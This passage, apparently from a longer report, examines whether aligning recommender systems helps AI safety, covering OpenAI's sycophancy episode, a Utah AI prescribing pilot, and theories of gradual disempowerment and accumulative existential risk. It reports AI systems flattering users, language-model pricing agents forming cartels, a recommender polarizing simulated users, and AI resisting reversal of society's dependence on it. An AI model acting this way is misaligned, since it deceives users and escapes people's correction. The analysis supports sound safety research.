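Consumer products could also be a good place to learn how to make AI safer. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that work on recommenders would help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They used "aligned" to describe a recommender that serves, roughly, what users would want with more information and more time to think.

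They based this on problems that the two kinds of system share:

- Both have to withstand manipulation, and governments and marketers already attack recommenders with more resources than any internal test team has.
- Both have to learn from a small amount of careful human feedback and a large amount of careless feedback.
- Both need to understand goals that people express in ordinary language, such as wanting to get fit or see more of their friends.
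- Both have to explain their choices and ask people what they want, which means that developers must learn how real people respond.

A recommender has millions of users, so researchers can quickly find out which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon suggested, for example, sending users a monthly summary of how they spent their time and letting them set a better balance. They expected companies to invest heavily once someone showed that such ideas were practical and profitable.

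They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the problem of aligning AGI, and that this would reduce the risk from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%. The second guess doesn't obviously follow from the first, because solving 1% of a problem should remove more than 0.01% of the risk unless most of the benefit comes only when the solution is nearly complete. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything, so the case for aligning recommenders as a way to make AGI safer depends on the problems the two share.

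Vendrov and Nixon also described how such work could backfire. A company that can reduce anger in a feed can also increase it. Piccardi and colleagues later did both with one browser extension. A system that suppresses anger may hide justified anger about a genocide. Success with recommenders could also make people trust AI too much, if the methods that worked on weak systems failed on stronger ones.

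### The objection that recommenders don't plan

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that anyone whose main concern is AGI should work on AGI directly. He thinks the central difficulty lies with systems that act deliberately and plan for new situations, which he doesn't think recommenders do. He also found the evidence that recommenders harm people weak. The authors accepted that criticism and added a correction in 2021, saying their main argument didn't depend on that evidence.

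They did not accept the point about plans. They replied that some recommenders use reinforcement learning and can produce new and complex sequences of actions to reach an objective. They added that these systems also operate in a changing world, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers often used. Shah asked how they knew. He thought that most such systems just repeat what worked before, with possible exceptions among the very largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

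Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation supports each side a little. The system that learned to polarize its simulated users carried out something like a plan, but it found that plan by trial and error and didn't have to work out a strategy for a kind of user it had never encountered.

Language-model agents can plan an unfamiliar task, carry out the steps and revise the plan when something goes wrong, which are abilities Shah thought were missing. They also do consumer work. In simulated markets, language models that set prices have tried to avoid price wars and have even formed cartels. Researchers can therefore study planning, and even collusion, in consumer settings.

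The objection is now much weaker for such agents, but it still applies to an ordinary feed, whose ranker only predicts how a user will respond to each post. The warning about false confidence also still applies, and it is more pressing for stronger agents. A shopping agent that behaves well under a spending limit may not behave well with a government's budget, and a developer can't tell from customers' returns whether it will.

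So far, the methods described here have mostly moved from language models to consumer products. Kuaishou borrowed a training technique from language models, though chatbot companies adopted A/B tests of return visits from consumer software. This doesn't refute Vendrov and Nixon, who argued that more research on recommenders would be useful. They didn't claim that companies were already doing it.

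### How platforms have corrected their rankers

Both of them contributed to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that collected cases in which companies changed a recommender to serve some human value. One of the earliest cases involved clickbait. Recommenders that maximized clicks rewarded misleading headlines, so Yahoo and Facebook began to measure how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained software on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than measures designed by hand.

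Other cases involved goals that are harder to define. Twitter tested a model of toxic language as part of a measure of "healthy conversation", though such models can have racial and gender biases. Spotify called a playlist fair if it mixed artists of differing popularity. Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for wellbeing but had published nothing on whether wellbeing improved. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray later helped run, did measure effects on users.

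Stray and colleagues found the same three steps in most cases, and called the practice "values engineering". Designers notice and name a problem, build a way to detect it, usually from examples that people have labelled, and then adjust the system to make the problem less common. They can adjust the training, the choice of which versions to launch, or the final ranking.

These cases are good evidence that companies can optimize for something other than engagement when they decide to. But companies react to one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and each correction can take months or years. A correction can also cause the next problem. For example, a platform that optimizes for time spent instead of clicks gets less clickbait but perhaps more compulsive use. Designers are also most likely to notice problems that affect them and their friends. The paper recommends involving users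 earlier and borrowing methods from AI alignment, though Vendrov and Nixon had again hoped the borrowing would go the other way.

### What OpenAI changed about its launches

OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode with the same three steps: it recognized the problem after release, began adding tests for sycophancy, and changed its rules for launching a model. There is no evidence that it copied these steps from recommender companies, and any engineer might have taken them. Like those companies, OpenAI was reactive. Its launch process still had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had built one in 2022.

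Before the episode, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. In May 2025 it promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to describe known limitations when announcing updates.

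If a company decides whether to launch by adding up scores, a large enough gain in return visits can always outweigh a worse personality. A rule that blocks the launch for a serious fault prevents this. But somebody still has to decide how bad a fault must be before the rule applies, and a company under competitive pressure may be lenient.

There is some evidence of improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 validated users less and resisted delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results are about the model's behaviour, which a company can improve without keeping its promises about launches. Better evidence would be a version that did well in A/B tests but that OpenAI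 held back because of its behaviour, though companies seldom announce such decisions.

### A staged release in medicine

On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The table compares this release with that of the GPT-4o update.

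| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Utah acne pilot, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Reply on almost any subject | Choose from a short list of topical treatments |
| Early stage | Expert testing and an A/B test on a small number of users | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Next stage | Release to all users over two days | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
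| Later checks | Monitoring of early use and feedback | A physician checks a weekly sample |

The pilot is also a relatively low-stakes setting within medicine, since mistakes with acne cream are usually mild and a doctor can change the treatment. Its main advantage over an A/B test is that physicians judge the result. A patient may be happy with the wrong cream, just as ChatGPT's users were happy with flattery. A physician can recognize a wrong prescription on the day the AI writes it, before the patient develops a rash, so expert review makes feedback both faster and better.

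The review process has limits. If the AI made an obvious mistake with 3% of patients, the chance of at least one among the first 100 would be about 95%. If it caused a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing a case among the first 500 would be only about 5%, and the weekly samples might not find it either. Restricting the AI to a short list of mild treatments probably protects patients from rare disasters better than the reviews do.

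OpenAI could not have a specialist approve every reply to hundreds of millions of people, but it did have experts try HH before the launch, so a shortage of expert review doesn't explain what went wrong. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 could only advise, whereas a physician in Utah who disapproves of one of the first prescriptions can stop it.

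## Could many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Christiano proposed the low-stakes case, but it troubled him that nobody can check a whole society the way physicians can review an AI's prescriptions. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps over thousands of days. Every decision in that world would be low-stakes, but the world could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people couldn't understand what AI was doing.

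Researchers call a catastrophe existential if it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Slow versions often end in disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but no longer influence the direction of their civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Dependence on a technology isn't enough, since city residents depend on electricity but can still change who runs the grid.

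### Harms that cancel, add or compound

Suppose a million people each see a news story that moves their opinion of a policy by one point. If a separate coin toss decides the direction for each person, the average opinion will typically move by about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001 points. If one ranking formula moves everyone in the same direction, the average moves by one point, a thousand times as far.

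Even slightly correlated errors don't average out. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of r, the typical shift in the average of N users is

√(r + (1 − r)/N)

With a correlation of 0.01 between users' shifts, a million users shift by about 0.1 points on average, and adding more users hardly reduces this. Personalized feeds push people in many directions, which keeps the correlation low. But a company trains its feed on the same objective for everyone, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on moved users in a conservative direction on average.

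Small effects in opposite directions cancel out only in the average. If half the users move a point to the left and half move a point to the right, the two groups end up further apart. Similarly, undercharging one customer doesn't compensate another who was overcharged.

Harms can also cause further harm, as when people who have lost trust in the news become easier to mislead. Suppose a society suffers one new unit of damage a year, and existing damage grows by 10% a year unless somebody repairs it.

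| Share of existing damage repaired each year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (harms compound) | 16 | 98 | 1,164 |
| 10% (harms add) | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 20% (damage levels off) | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Both societies suffer the same new harm each year. If a society collapses at 100 units of damage, the one that repairs nothing collapses in its 26th year, while the one that repairs a fifth of its damage never reaches 10 units. In this model, small harms become a catastrophe only if repair is too slow, so anyone who argues that a slow catastrophe could happen has to explain why people wouldn't repair the damage fast enough.

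### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Christiano gave one explanation in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Trial and error works for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test its way to helping Bob decide whether he should.
- Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through far more strategies.
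- Organizations with measurable goals outcompete the others and control a growing share of resources.
- People correct bad measures for a while, but eventually the whole system becomes too complex for them to understand.
- Measurable goals therefore end up determining society's direction, in place of what people intend.

Commerce is one of his main examples. He writes that companies will deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit", which he expects will eventually mean mostly manipulation, theft and the capture of regulators.

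Consumer products provide good evidence that optimizing a convenient measure can go wrong. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts. The claim about competition is more doubtful. In *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that a company that optimizes short-term customer retention will lose its customers in the long term. In the longer tests at Facebook and YouTube, low-quality content increased use only at first, which supports his objection.

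Christiano replies that long-term profit, growth and survival are measurable too. That seems right, and it means competition can close the gap between clicks and profit. The argument then narrows to the gap between profit and what is good for customers. The increased margins at German petrol stations and the fraudulent adverts on Meta's platforms are both examples of this gap.

There is much less evidence that people can no longer understand what has gone wrong. Meta's staff, for example, understood the scam adverts well enough to estimate the revenue from them. The company was slow to act because acting would have cost it money.

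Christiano doesn't think today's feeds are very dangerous in themselves. When Ngo suggested that Facebook's feed weakly steers the future towards political polarization, Christiano answered that it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Making the toaster better at toasting won't give it influence over anything else. He considers A/B testing much closer to real steering. If a company tested changes on more people and over longer periods, it would move society towards whatever result it used to pick the winning change. He also thinks researchers will most likely solve the underlying problem, and he meant the essay to describe what happens if they don't.

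### A weakened society and a sudden shock

Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

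She argues that AI disrupts many parts of society at once, that these disruptions worsen one another, and that each leaves society less able to correct the next. A shock that a healthy society would survive can then be fatal. In her illustration, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, job losses and rights violations precede a cyberattack that blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they see and hear can't work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

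Recommenders contribute to the manipulation in this scenario because the AI assistants built into them keep adjusting how they influence each person based on that person's responses. Kasirzadeh cites her simulation with Evans in support. Shopping plays almost no part, and feeds mainly make recovery harder. The economic damage comes from automation, financial trading and rival trade blocs, so the scenario would be largely unchanged even if every feed and shop worked perfectly.

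Experiments on live feeds have found small changes in hostility and political opinion. The argument that small harms could add up to a catastrophe depends on such changes making people less able to cooperate in an emergency, which the experiments didn't measure.

The claim that society couldn't recover is weaker still. Earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a global crisis would be permanent.

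### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any single shock. They make six claims, and consumer products offer more evidence for some than for others.

| Claim | Evidence from feeds and shops |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Good. Most shops must please their customers, but some profit at their expense |
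| People maintain this by voting and buying, and because these systems need human work and thought | Good for buying, since returns and lost sales correct many bad recommendations |
| If AI replaces people, they lose both kinds of influence | Early. The position of a product on a page can decide what a shopping agent buys |
| Where a system rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively | Strong, from pricing software and chatbots trained on approval |
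| Trouble in one system makes the others worse | Little that anyone has measured |
| If all of them drift together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes | None |

In the economy, the argument depends mostly on AI replacing workers. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on things they want, which is how companies learn what to produce. If AI did most of the work, people might have little to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Recommendation affects the influence that customers still have, because companies learn less about what people want when software chooses the purchases. Better recommenders would preserve that influence but would not replace lost wages.

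Feeds matter more to the argument about culture. They already influence which songs, jokes and political ideas find an audience, and companies use A/B tests to find what spreads. Until recently, people made nearly everything that feeds chose from, and an idea that ruined its followers was unlikely to last. AI can now produce culture as well as select it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture could change too fast for societies to develop "cultural antibodies", or defences against harmful ideas.

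People might not experience these accumulated harms as a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so boycotts and elections may never correct a harmful change. The lock-in hypothesis describes a similar feedback loop for chatbots. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* extends the concern to recommendation feeds but acknowledges that the evidence on polarization is inconclusive.

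Cultural change probably isn't completely self-concealing. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could see that something was wrong, even if they couldn't fix it on their own. If the change were completely self-concealing, no survey could detect it, and the claim would be impossible to test.

### Wouldn't people respond?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only feedback that makes things worse. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who discusses society's ability to correct itself, though mainly to explain how that ability declines. But Jedlička is right that the people in these scenarios are strangely passive compared with real ones. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have struck for rules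 on AI, and other protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data.

Countries also respond differently. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects development to lead to different outcomes in different places, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. These differences also give people in one country a chance to see what another has avoided.

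Resistance doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he expects conflict over AI to cause sudden disruptions. His argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't show that the future will be safe.

The record of consumer technology gives some support to the view that people correct harms before they add up. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days, American states forced Meta to limit children's use, and several governments have banned personalized prices. People also tend to notice a bad objective when the result is absurd, though few harms from a recommendation feed are that obvious. When the mathematician George Dantzig had an early computer plan his diet, it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar, and he changed the instructions.

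When a shop's recommendations are poor, users can leave, and new companies can offer them something better. This works less well for a social network that has become a collective trap, where people stay because others do. A rival that also optimizes engagement may draw users away from a harmful feed without fixing what made it harmful.

The most direct objection is that the measured effects are tiny. Changing the ranking for several months altered affective polarization by about 0.03 SD. If every further six months added the same amount, the effect would reach 0.6 SD after ten years, which is large, but it would stay at 0.03 SD if it levelled off. The experiments so far don't show which would happen, and they don't justify assuming steady growth.

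### Why repair might slow down

Emergencies can draw attention away from slow harms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments keep rescuing industries from visible collapse while people's part in the economy shrinks unnoticed. The scenario isn't evidence, but Facebook was slow to act even in Myanmar, where the harm was obvious. Christiano suggests that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would persuade them to address the cause.

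Dependence on AI could make a problem hard to fix even after people recognize it. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano said that society will eventually be unable to undo its reliance on AI because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, will oppose the change. Jedlička describes a human version, in which the employees of AI companies and the firms that serve them form a political bloc to defend the technology. Something similar already happens on a small scale. When Meta considered acting against fraudulent advertisers, for example, it weighed the benefits against the revenue it would lose.

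Feeds could also weaken the institutions that correct them. Journalists helped expose many of the harms on social platforms, but X's algorithm showed people far fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed did. If news organizations lose readers this way and employ fewer reporters, the next fault may take longer to find. Society would then repair a smaller share of the damage each year, and could move from the bottom row of the table of accumulating damage to the top row even if new harm did not increase.

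Small harms adding up is the most plausible way an ordinary feed could cause a serious long-term problem, but nobody has measured whether it happens. For now, courts and regulators seem to be getting more active, but their recent cases against platforms could be a late response to harm that began a decade ago.

### What would count as evidence?

Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and simulations that could detect when society is approaching a critical threshold, but doesn't say where the threshold lies. Without one, someone who expects a collapse can interpret any quiet decade as the early part of the curve. Total damage is also a poor early guide. In the example above, the society heading for collapse has 16 units of damage after ten years and the stable one has 6.5, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. The speed at which harm grows and how well people repair it would be better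 measures.

| What to observe | For the accumulative view | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A feed's effect on its users over several years | It keeps growing | It levels off or fades |
| Different platforms and AI models | They push people in the same direction | Their errors largely cancel |
| Time from the first warning to an effective remedy | It gets longer as AI spreads | It gets shorter |
| A government's ban on a harmful feature | The harm continues, or the government retreats because too much depends on the feature | The harm falls and the ban lasts |
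| Places where news outlets lose their audience to feeds | Companies and officials face less scrutiny | Other watchdogs take over |

Companies could start filling in the first row now by keeping some users on a chronological timeline for years, as Twitter did, and asking them each year how much they trust the news and other people. Researchers would have to compare whole towns or regions to learn about scrutiny and cooperation.

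The evidence on repair is thin and mixed. The delay between warning and response fell from about five years over Myanmar to three over Instagram and one at Character.AI, but three such different cases don't establish a trend. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the conversations Claude's users rated during 2025, a growing share had the potential to distort users' beliefs or choices, though this may only reflect a change in who left ratings.
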